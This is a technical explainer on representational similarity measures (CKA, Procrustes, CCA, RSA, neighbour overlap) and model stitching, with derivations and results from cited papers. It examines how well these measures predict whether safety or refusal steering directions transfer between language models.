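Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, it builds a table of dissimilarities between pairs of texts, usually one minus the correlation between their activations, and then correlates the two models' tables. Linear CKA is closely related to RSA, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) reports that it matches a whitened form of RSA under certain conditions.

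Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares which texts are nearest to each other in each model and ignores the exact distances. For each text i, it finds the k nearest other texts in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), often with k = 10, and computes the fraction that appears in both sets, |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k. The score is the average over texts.

| Score | Changes to one model that leave it the same |
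|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts |
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation, shifts |
| SVCCA | As for CCA, if the retained components span the same space |
| Procrustes distance, after rescaling | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts |
| RSA with correlations and ranks | Rescaling one text's activation; any change that keeps the dissimilarities in the same order |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each text's set of neighbours |

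### The score contains no map

CKA and the other scores do not depend on which map M the experimenter fits. Procrustes distance involves a rotation, but that rotation is the one that best fits the data, not the map used to transfer the edit.

One could instead compare the map's predictions with the true target activations, using CKA(XMᵀ, Y). This depends on M, but not enough. For any rotation Q,

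CKA(XMᵀQ, Y) = CKA(XMᵀ, Y),

so an experimenter who follows a good map with a random rotation gets a useless map with an unchanged score. Held-out R² doesn't have this flaw, because rotating the predictions moves them away from the true activations.

Even the best possible map can fail to carry an edit between models with a nearly perfect score. Suppose each model has two features. They share the first, which has variance 100 in both. The second has variance 1 and is unrelated in the two models, and in the source it carries the safety concept. Dividing by the number of texts, we get

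XᵀX = YᵀY = [100, 0; 0, 1], YᵀX = [100, 0; 0, 0],

so

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10000/10001 ≈ 0.9999.

The best linear map copies the first feature and predicts the average for the second. It leaves 1 of the 101 units of variance unexplained, for an R² of 100/101, or about 0.99. The safety direction in the source is (0, 1), and this map sends it to (0, 0), so the transferred edit changes nothing in the target.

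A map fitted on real data would hide this failure. With 10,000 texts, chance correlations would leave a coefficient of roughly 0.01, positive or negative, between the two unrelated features. The mapped safety direction would then be about (0, −0.01), and rescaling it to length one would turn it into a full-strength push along a feature unrelated to safety.

Most of the other scores do no better here. Procrustes distance is 2/101, or about 0.02 on its scale from 0 to 2. SVCCA with the usual threshold of 99% of the variance keeps only the first feature and gives a perfect score of 1. CCA, however, drops to 0.5 because it counts both features equally. Nearest-neighbour overlap would also fall with enough texts. With a thousand, a typical text has dozens of others close to it on the shared feature, and the second feature determines which are nearest.

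But CCA and neighbour overlap can't show whether the edit will carry over either. If the shared feature carried the safety concept instead, the activations and all the scores would be the same, but the edit would carry over perfectly. No score for the activations as a whole can distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't depend on the direction that the edit uses.

### Too few texts

CKA can also be high when the two models share nothing at all. The diagonal of XXᵀ holds each text's dot product with itself, which is always positive. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonal dwarfs everything else and any two such tables look alike. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for purely random data with p and q dimensions,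 which simplifies to

CKA ≈ √(p / (p + n + 1)) · √(q / (q + n + 1)).

For the two Llamas' widths of 2,048 and 8,192, this gives a CKA of 0.96 with 128 texts, 0.77 with 1,000, 0.28 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their CKA should be inflated less. The inflation was evidently small in the study by Armstrong and colleagues, since mismatching the prompts lowered CKA to 0.01.

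Murphy and colleagues found the problem in real data when they compared two image networks with human brain recordings. With magnetoencephalography, ordinary CKA was equally high whether or not the recordings matched the images given to the networks. With functional MRI, CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for a shuffled one.

The remedy is an estimator that leaves the diagonal out. Set the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ to zero, call the results K and L, and write 1 for the vector of ones. Then compute

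H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1) / (n−2)] / (n(n−3)).

The first term compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two correct for the averages. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It stays near zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues checked this by comparing a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily as they added columns, while the debiased score stayed the same. On the brain data, the debiased score was zero for random and shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for functional MRI but still zero for magnetoencephalography, so the apparent similarity in the magnetoencephalography data was entirely an artefact.

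Debiasing fully solves this problem for linear CKA, but it doesn't help with the two-feature example, where the score stays at 0.9999 however many texts are used.

The choice of texts also adds noise, particularly to local scores. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew subsets of images and recomputed CKA between six image models. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while an RBF version with a small σ still varied slightly more with 30,000.

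### Outliers and displaced groups

Other weaknesses of CKA push the score down. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a set of activations, make a copy, and move some of the points in the copy a distance c in one direction. Let S be the points that stay put and ρ their share, at most one half. As c grows, the CKA between original and copy approaches

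ρ/(1−ρ) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √d,

where d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the effective dimension. It is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance, and equals the number of dimensions if all hold the same amount.

The formula also covers moving a single point, in which case the first factor is about 1/n. With 10,000 texts, an effective dimension of 25 and a point of typical size, the limit is about 0.0005. Moving one text's activation far enough can therefore lower the score from 1 to almost 0, even with 10,000 texts. This is a risk with language models, because the first token often has a very large activation.

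Moving a whole group of points lowers CKA over a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and shifted one cube. CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, although nothing changed within either cube and the two stayed apart. They then shifted one class of an image classifier's activations in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, even though the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

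They could also train a network to have almost any CKA scores they liked. They trained an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy further, keeping its outputs while changing the grid of CKA scores between its layers. They made all the layers look alike, then all different, and then arranged the scores into pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. A plot of the last layer of the network whose layers all looked alike showed that training had pushed part of one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

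Edits often transfer successfully despite a low score of this kind. Suppose the displaced texts are all computer code and the edit concerns truthfulness. If code makes up the same share of the true statements as of the false ones, the displacement cancels out of their difference of means, and the steering direction stays the same.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several scores and plotting the activations. An RBF kernel with a small σ wasn't affected by the shifted cube, but in the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues the same setting found the right layer only 80.6% of the time. Leaving out first tokens and other extreme points also helps, but the experimenter has to judge which points don't matter. Harmful prompts may well form a small, distant cluster in a set of ordinary texts, and trimming that cluster could remove the texts that define a refusal direction.

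### Low-variance directions

A failure similar to the one in the artificial two-feature example occurs in real language models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last-layer activations of BERT, an early transformer, and deleted their principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured how far the remaining activations were from the originals. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different starting weights.

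By that standard, CKA did not detect the change until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold when they had deleted about 85% of the components and probe accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the activations, crossed its threshold at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

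The reason is how the scores weight each direction. If two sets of activations have the same principal components, with standard deviations sᵢ and tᵢ, Procrustes distance adds up (sᵢ − tᵢ)², while CKA is built from the products sᵢ²tᵢ². A direction with a tenth of the standard deviation therefore counts a hundredth as much in Procrustes distance and a ten-thousandth as much in CKA.

Scores that weight directions more evenly have the opposite problem. Random differences between training runs mostly affect low-variance directions, and CCA-type scores are sensitive to these differences. The seventh layers of two BERT models that differ only in their initial weights have a lower projection-weighted CCA similarity than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

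Ding and colleagues then tested how well each score tracks differences in what networks can do. They assembled large sets of networks and computed the rank correlation between each network's distance from the best one and its shortfall in accuracy.

| What varies | Accuracy measured | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
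| Deleted components, starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance is the most consistent score and a reasonable default if only one is used. But the last two rows matter more for safety edits, which also have to work on inputs that differ from everyday text. Those rows cover behaviour on unusual inputs among models that perform about equally on ordinary ones, and every score is nearly uninformative there.

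### Huge dimensions and untrained networks

If one dimension in each model is much larger than the others, the CKA formula reduces to the squared correlation between those two dimensions, and the thousands of others have almost no effect on the score. The score can then be close to 0 for models with much in common, or close to 1 for models that share little if both large dimensions follow something trivial like text length.

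Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two small models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, and then compared untrained versions of the same two models with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its score serves as a baseline. (All three measures in the table are similarities, so higher means more alike.)

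| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |

Training removed almost all the similarity that CKA and Procrustes measured between the models, but it produced the similarity measured by neighbour overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the drop in CKA and Procrustes to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models. Neighbour overlap is more robust to such dimensions because it depends on the order of distances rather than their size.

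Having too few texts may well have contributed. The comparison used 24 pairs of concepts, so presumably 48 items. For that many items of random data at these models' widths (896 and 768 dimensions), the approximation from Murphy and colleagues gives a CKA of about 0.94. The untrained activations probably spread over many directions, which inflates the score, while a few huge dimensions in the trained ones would remove both the inflation and most of the real signal. Debiasing would show how much each effect matters. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and an unusual one, since Qwen2 reads text from left to right and FLAN-T5's encoder reads in both directions.

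Usama and Chang made the same comparison on a larger scale, with 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. Untrained models again had higher CKA than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612. This time they also had higher neighbour overlap, 0.592 against 0.435. Having too few texts can't explain the overlap, because two unrelated models would share only about 0.6% of their five nearest neighbours among 800 problems.

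The two studies may disagree because they used different inputs. Problems from the same benchmark share wording and format, and even an untrained network gives similar activations to texts with many tokens in common. Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of concepts chosen to have little wording in common, so an untrained network was much less likely to give them similar activations. If that is right, a high neighbour overlap between two trained models can partly reflect shared wording and format, so it is worth running an untrained baseline on the same texts.

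Standardising each dimension, or removing the few largest, stops the largest dimensions from dominating CKA, but it also gives every noisy dimension more weight, which is the weakness of CCA. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem of scale, but matching neighbours are not enough to transfer a steering direction. The choice of score can also change a study's conclusion. Cárdenas Piepereit compared three left-to-right models with one another and with FLAN-T5. CKA was higher among the left-to-right models (0.16 to 0.42) than between any of them and FLAN-T5 (0.11 or less), but neighbour overlap gave largely the same range of scores for both groups of pairs.

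### What the scores predict

A score with all these flaws could still be useful if it predicted which transfers work. The largest recent comparison is in *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026), which introduces COMPASS, a method for choosing which two models to combine before doing the work of combining them. The paper tests two ways of combining models. The first connects an image model to a text model through a small adapter, and success means finding the right caption for an image. The second averages the weights of two versions of one image model fine-tuned for different tasks, and success means keeping the accuracy of both. The table shows the rank correlation between each similarity score and success, over 72 pairs of image and text models and 392 merges.

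| Score | Image–text alignment | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| RSA | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Linear CKA | 0.34 | 0.25 |

COMPASS multiplies a pair's neighbour overlap by an estimate of how much agreement the models' kind of training allows. For image–text pairs, this estimate is the image model's average overlap with a library of text models. The product reaches 0.91 for alignment and 0.70 for merging.

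These are good results, but neighbour overlap had an advantage in the alignment test because Gröger and colleagues used it to choose the layers at which they connected the models. CKA also did considerably better in the paper's main comparison, with an ordinary correlation of 0.63 on the same image–text task, so its poor result in the table is partly due to the set-up.

The prediction is also much weaker among similar candidates. For merges of a single base model, the median correlation between the COMPASS score and success drops from 0.70 to 0.28, because most of the variation in success lies between base models. Choosing among several releases of one model family to carry a refusal direction is closer to this case. Both tasks also use the whole space of activations or weights, whereas a safety edit uses one direction. Neighbour overlap may also predict how well a single direction transfers,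 but these experiments don't test that.

Usama and Chang give more direct reasons for doubt. They sorted their 800 problems by how many of the 14 models solved each one. CKA was higher on the hard problems (0.897) than on the easy ones (0.830), except in mathematics, where it was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. CKA was also higher where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). At least outside mathematics, a higher CKA did not go with more similar behaviour.

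CKA depended much more on depth than on difficulty. Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This complicates transferring edits, because the layers with the highest CKA aren't necessarily the ones where an edit works. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction worked only late in the model.

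The study's test of causal influence, in which removing the shared information about correctness changed few answers, is suggestive but small. The lower figure, 1.5%, comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved, so it represents about one of at most 70 answers. The higher figure, 5.5%, is an average over eight models with 60 to 100 problems each, and the models' individual figures range from 3% to 7%. The study also removed information from answers that were already correct. Adding a steering direction is a different intervention and can have a large effect even if the model makes little use of that direction on its own.

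### When a high CKA does guarantee a good map

Under some conditions, CKA does provide information about maps. If it is exactly 1, YYᵀ is a multiple of XXᵀ, so the target activations are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the source's, and a perfect linear map exists.

Below 1, the guarantee depends on the effective dimension d of the target activations. Let P be the projection onto everything that a linear map can build from X. The best map's R² is then tr(P·YYᵀ) / tr(YYᵀ). Only the part of YYᵀ inside P contributes to the numerator of CKA, so

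CKA ≤ ‖P·YYᵀ·P‖ / ‖YYᵀ‖.

The matrix P·YYᵀ·P has no negative eigenvalues, so its norm is at most its trace, which is R² · tr(YYᵀ). Since tr(YYᵀ) / ‖YYᵀ‖ = √d, it follows that

R² ≥ CKA / √d.

In the two-feature example, d is about 1.02, and the bound of 0.99 nearly equals the true R². The bound weakens quickly as the variance spreads over more directions. With an effective dimension of 25, a CKA of 0.84 guarantees an R² of only 0.17. The true R² may be much higher, but CKA alone can't establish that. The bound also applies only to the best map for the texts in question, so a map fitted on too few texts, or on different ones, can fall short of it.

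For an edit, we need a guarantee about one direction. Suppose the edit uses a principal component that holds a share f of the source's variance, and the target has no trace of it. Then the component contributes nothing to the numerator of CKA, and

CKA ≤ √(1 − f²d),

where d is now the effective dimension of the source. Only a score above this limit rules out that the component is missing. In the two-feature example the limit is 0.99995, just above the actual score of 0.9999. With an effective dimension of 25, a CKA of 0.84 is compatible with the complete absence of a component that holds up to 11% of the variance. The average score in the refusal experiments was also 0.84, and a refusal direction could easily hold less variance than that on ordinary prompts.

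A low CKA doesn't rule out a good map either. Suppose two models have the same two features, with variances of 100 and 1 in the source and 1 and 100 in the target. A linear map that divides the first feature by 10 and multiplies the second by 10 has an R² of 1, but CKA is 200/10001, or about 0.02. The scores differ because the R² of a least-squares map weights directions by their variance in the target only, whereas CKA weights them by their variance in both models.

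### Screening layers and model pairs

Similarity scores are still useful for deciding where to try fitting a map. The 16-layer and 80-layer Llamas have 1,280 pairs of layers. Running each model once over a few thousand texts gives the activations needed to score every pair, and the scores can reduce the list to a handful. The best-matching layers may come too early to influence behaviour, so it makes sense to search only target layers where some native edit is known to work.

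The same approach works for choosing between source models. Gröger and colleagues estimate that scoring all 190 pairs of their 19 image models and 10 text models takes 29 runs and about 21 minutes, while aligning every pair would take at least 86 hours. Neighbour overlap has the best record for this purpose, and adding debiased CKA or Procrustes distance takes almost no extra compute once the activations are available. If the scores disagree, the first things to check for are a few huge dimensions or outlying texts.

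Similarity scores can also help catch mistakes early. If the debiased CKA of correctly paired texts is no higher than that of shuffled ones, the experimenter may have misaligned the texts or recorded activations at the wrong token. If it's no higher than for untrained networks, the similarity may come from the texts and the architecture rather than from what the models learned. A low score that passes both checks is a reason to try other layers, but fitting a ridge map and measuring its held-out R² takes little extra work, and the map may still be good.

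## Model stitching

Model stitching tests a map by feeding mapped source activations into the target's later layers and measuring how well the hybrid performs. CKA doesn't evaluate the map, and held-out R² checks the map's predictions without running the target on them. Stitching is closer to how a safety edit works, since an edit also acts through those later layers. But a hybrid can perform perfectly even when the two models have nothing in common, especially if the experimenter trained the map on the same task used to test it.

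### Building the hybrid

Write f≤i for the source's layers up to layer i, and g>j for the target's layers above layer j. A connector T, usually a linear map plus an offset, joins them into the hybrid

h(x) = g>j(T(f≤i(x))).

The experimenter freezes both models, trains only T, and runs the hybrid h on unseen test data. The stitching penalty is L(h) − L(g), where L is the test loss or error rate and g is the unmodified target. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that swapping in the source's early layers lowers the target's accuracy by 3 points. If the penalty is zero or negative, the target performs at least as well with the source's early layers as with its own.

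Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, when they found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places could be plugged into AlexNet, an image classifier trained on objects. In 2021, two papers developed stitching into a general way of comparing networks, one by Csiszárik and colleagues and the other by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. When Bansal and colleagues stitched image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, error rose by at most 3 points. When they stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, error rose by at most 5 points, while CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

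Stitching can also show which of two networks has the better early layers, which a symmetric score like CKA can't do. When Bansal and colleagues took the early layers from a network with more training data, longer training or greater width, the target's performance improved. Unlike CKA, stitching ignores whatever the target doesn't need. If we append a thousand random numbers to every source activation, CKA falls, but the connector can give them zero weight.

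The same property is a weakness for safety edits. In the two-feature example, the best map loses the feature that carries the safety concept. Stitching would reveal this only if the target needed that feature to do well on the test data.

The connector has to be simple. Bansal and colleagues found that if they also retrained all the target's later layers, a trained source and a random one could give similar results. They therefore used a linear connector, applied identically at every position, and checked it by stitching in an untrained source, which produced a high penalty, particularly at later layers.

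### Four ways to train the connector

The result depends on what the experimenter trains T to do. Hard label matching trains the hybrid to give the right answer y, by minimising the average of

−log h_y(x),

where h_y(x) is the probability that the hybrid gives to y. In a language model, y would be the actual next token.

Soft label matching replaces the right answer with the target's own output probabilities:

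−Σ_t g_t(x) log h_t(x),

summed over all possible answers t. This equals the KL divergence of the hybrid's output from the target's, plus a term that doesn't depend on T. The connector is therefore learning to reproduce the target's predictions, mistakes included.

Direct matching ignores outputs and minimises the distance between activations,

‖T(f≤i(x)) − g≤j(x)‖.

With squared distances and a linear connector, this is the least-squares fit of the earlier section.

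Functional latent alignment, which Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg introduce in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, also compares the later layers. If h_l(x) and g_l(x) are the activations of the hybrid and the target at layer l, and the target has k layers, it minimises

Σ C_l · ‖h_l(x) − g_l(x)‖ / ‖g_l(x)‖, for l from j to k − 1.

The weights C_l add up to one and are equal by default. Dividing by the length of the target's activation keeps layers with large activations from dominating.

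Both forms of label matching allow any activation that leads to the right output, however strange. Direct matching penalises every deviation, including those along directions that don't affect the later layers. Functional latent alignment falls in between, because it only lightly penalises deviations that disappear after one layer.

A hybrid can validate a map M for carrying an edit only if it contains M itself. If the experimenter first trains the connector further on the task, the penalty measures the retrained connector instead of M. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their Gemma experiment by training their maps to match activations and only then measuring the hybrid's prediction loss.

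### Stitching noise into a classifier

A low penalty after label matching can be weak evidence that two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image classifier on greyscale handwritten digits and another on plain patches of colour. They stitched the colour network's early layers into the digit network and trained the connector to assign each colour to a digit class. The digit network alone recognised 99.0% of digits. The stitched network classified 100% of the colour patches correctly at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no shapes.

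They then replaced the source network with artificial activations. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to each to make 6,000 activations per class. These could also be stitched into a digit classifier without loss.

The same happened with larger networks. The table shows how often the hybrid's first choice was correct for each point where the connector fed into the target. "Stylised" is a network trained on images with uninformative textures, so it had to rely on shape.

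| Source → target | Before block 2 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final classifier | Target on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 19% | 25% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet → stylised | 59% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 56% |
| Stylised → ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

In the birdsong row, the source turns photographs from ten classes into activations, and a network trained on spectrograms of ten bird species classifies them. When stitched just before the final classifier, this hybrid is more accurate than the birdsong network is on birds. The percentages aren't fully comparable, since noise in tight clusters is easier to classify than real photographs. But the usual standard requires only that a hybrid match the target's own accuracy, and both pairs meet it.

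Stitching failed at every layer when the stylised network was the source for ImageNet, and at the earliest layers when noise was the source. Smith and colleagues trained each of these connectors for only 20 passes over the data, without tuning, so some failures may come from this training rather than from the models.

In another experiment, they cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a connector trained on labels shifted by one, so the correct output for an image of a 7 was 8. This also worked, especially at later layers. The connector had learned to turn the network's activation for one digit into its activation for another.

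### How a linear connector solves the task

Smith and colleagues suggest that their hybrids work because the source activations form well-separated clusters. When they added more noise around each cluster, accuracy fell. A little geometry shows why clusters are enough. Let m₁, …, m_K be the centres of the source's clusters and a₁, …, a_K typical target activations for the K classes. If the source has at least K − 1 dimensions and the centres are in general position, there is a linear map plus an offset with

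T(m₁) = a₁, …, T(m_K) = a_K.

It doesn't matter what the clusters represent or which cluster goes with which class. The labels supply the correspondence, and the connector stores it.

Just before the final layer, the target's activations drop out of the problem entirely. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove this for squared error when all that remains of the target is a linear layer W₂. If W₁ is the best linear readout of the source activations and the rows of W₂ are independent, the connector S = W₂⁺W₁, where W₂⁺ is the pseudoinverse, gives

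W₂S = W₁.

The hybrid then does exactly as well as a linear classifier trained on the source alone. The 88% in the birdsong row therefore mostly reflects how well an ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph. A language model has far more possible tokens than dimensions, so a connector can't reproduce every readout this way, but it can reproduce the readouts for a small set of answers, such as refusing or complying.

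Refusal needs even less. Suppose a probe w with offset c gives w·x + c ≈ 1 for the source's activations on harmful prompts and ≈ 0 on harmless ones. Let a₁ and a₀ be typical target activations for the two kinds of prompt. The connector

T(x) = a₀ + (w·x + c)(a₁ − a₀)

makes the hybrid refuse harmful prompts and accept harmless ones, but it has discarded everything else about the prompt. Its linear part is M = (a₁ − a₀)wᵀ, so any steering direction v arrives as

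Mv = (w·v)(a₁ − a₀).

This map can carry only one direction. After rescaling to length one, a refusal direction carried through it would exactly match the correct one. About half of all random directions would also come out as that refusal direction, and the other half would come out as its exact opposite. The map would still get a perfect score on a stitching test that measured only refusals.

### Maps flexible enough to align anything

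A more flexible connector makes the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a related test from interpretability research, which maps a network's activations to the variables of a simple algorithm. The map passes if replacing a variable's value with its value on another input changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. They prove that for any network and any algorithm, some invertible map passes this test, under conditions they consider reasonable. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible answer. The proof also assumes a countable set of inputs and a network large enough for the algorithm's structure.

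The same idea applies to stitching. If no two texts have the same source activation, we can define T(f≤i(x)) as any target activation that produces the desired output for x. The hybrid is then perfect even if the two models are unrelated. The source can even be untrained, since an untrained transformer almost certainly gives different texts different activations. This T is a lookup table, and a connector with enough capacity can approximate it on the training texts.

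Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. In their language-model task, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their non-linear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with untrained models of the Pythia family. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely, but were sometimes higher than the model's own score.

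Testing on new data helps only if the data differ from the training data in relevant ways. The flexible maps worked on unseen sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Choosing a map is hard when the models encode a concept non-linearly, because a linear map may miss the concept, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a non-linear map should be.

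### Activations the target never produces

Even a linear connector between similar networks can exploit quirks of the target. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten small ResNets and ten small vision transformers on the same images, with different starting weights. They then ran the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used for CKA, both between networks and within a single network. Within a network, each layer's best match should be itself. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

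| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid accuracy, hard label matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Hybrid accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Fit error, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

With hard labels, stitching often scored a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. This happened about three times out of four for the transformers. All the methods did poorly at matching layers between transformers, where guessing would be right 8% of the time.

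Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the connectors were producing activations unlike the target's own. For every target layer, they trained a separate detector to distinguish normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detector could separate the activations of hard-label connectors from the target's almost perfectly, even though the hybrids' accuracy was excellent. It could sometimes do so even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from a connector that changed nothing, because training on the labels had moved the connector away from this perfect solution.

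With direct matching, hybrids that performed well had activations that the detector classified as normal. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching, and regard label matching as useful mainly for showing that two layers are incompatible. The caution about poorly trained connectors applies to that use too.

Direct matching is also better for steering. A steering edit adds Mr to the target's own activations. If the connector produces activations the target never produces on its own, the hybrid's good performance is little evidence of how adding Mr affects the target's normal activations.

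Balogh and Jelasity also repeated two kinds of test that Ding and colleagues had used for similarity scores, but on image classifiers instead of language models. The accuracy of directly matched hybrids had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with differences in probe accuracy. Procrustes distance had been the most consistent score in the original tests, but here its correlations ranged from 0.99 to values that were not significant.

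### From a good fit to a working hybrid

Insulla and colleagues prove a bound that explains when direct matching should work. Let R_g be the target's mean squared error on the task and R_h the error of the best hybrid with a linear connector. Let A be the mean squared distance between the target's activations and the best linear prediction of them. Finally, suppose the target's later layers never stretch the distance between two activations by more than a factor κ. Then

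√R_h ≤ √R_g + κ√A.

The proof is that a connector error of size e changes the output by at most κe, and the root-mean-square of a sum of errors is at most the sum of their root-mean-squares.

If V is the total variance of the target's activations, A = (1 − R²)V, where R² belongs to the best linear map. The earlier inequality R² ≥ CKA/√d, with d the target's effective dimension, extends this to CKA:

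√R_h ≤ √R_g + κ√((1 − CKA/√d)V).

High alignment therefore guarantees a working hybrid if κ is small enough. But a hybrid can also work without high alignment, as Insulla and colleagues point out, and the clustered noise is an example.

In a deep network, κ may be too large for the bound to be useful. For example, if V = 1, κ = 10 and √R_g = 0.5, even an excellent R² of 0.99 gives a bound of 1.5 on √R_h. This bound rules out nothing, because the root-mean-square distance between predicted probabilities and correct answers can never exceed √2 (about 1.41). The bound is also stated for squared error rather than the log loss used for language models and, like the CKA inequality, applies only to the best possible map.

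### Compatibility in both directions

Direct matching can also miss a difference in what two models respond to. Suppose the source recognises dangerous requests by words such as "bomb", while the target recognises them by their meaning. If such words appear in every dangerous request in the fitting texts and nowhere else, a map can match the activations perfectly. A request for a bath bomb recipe would show the difference, but only if someone included one.

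Athanasiadis and colleagues look for such inputs automatically. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until they have an image x′ with

‖f≤i(x′) − f≤i(x)‖ / ‖f≤i(x)‖ ≤ ρ

for some small tolerance ρ. To the source's early layers, x and x′ are almost identical. They then train the connector on the new images, using the target's own response to x′ as the goal, and test the hybrid on ordinary images.

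If the target also treats x and x′ alike, the training goals hardly change and the hybrid still works. If it treats them differently, the connector learns to produce the wrong activations for ordinary images, and performance drops. Hard label matching can't detect this, because x′ keeps the label of x. The researchers therefore used hybrids with hard-label connectors as a check, and these performed much as before, so the artificial images weren't unusable.

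In one test, the source had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that indicated the class, while the target had learned from normal images. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at the deeper layers with all four objectives, including direct matching. With the artificial images, agreement fell to chance for the three objectives that use the target's responses.

The connector can even use a clue that neither model has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched two networks that had never seen the coloured pixels, using images that contained them. Under ordinary stitching, all four kinds of connector learned to use the clue. Training the connectors on the artificial images greatly reduced this effect, often to nearly zero.

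The two-way test is so strict that agreement fell somewhat even between networks that differed only in their starting weights, perhaps because images generated from noise are unlike either network's usual inputs. A difference on such images may not matter for an edit that acts on ordinary prompts. There is also no ground truth for how similar two networks are, and the experiments cover only image classifiers. Adapting the test to text would be harder, since tokens can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. A practical substitute would be to write pairs of prompts that the source model represents similarly and check whether the target model does too.

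### Replacing activations in a language model

For language models, the stitching test can be simpler. Armstrong and colleagues replace a single activation and compare the target's next-token predictions before and after. They take a prompt p that played no part in fitting the map, run the source on it, and map the activation at the last token. They rescale the result to the length of the target's own activation at that position and put it in that activation's place. The target's remaining layers then compute the next-token probabilities Q, which they compare with the original probabilities P:

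KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)).

Armstrong and colleagues average this over 100 prompts from each of nine domains, including school mathematics, programming and law. The test uses no labels and doesn't train the map further, so the map can't learn the task. They also use the result to choose between source models, with moderate success.

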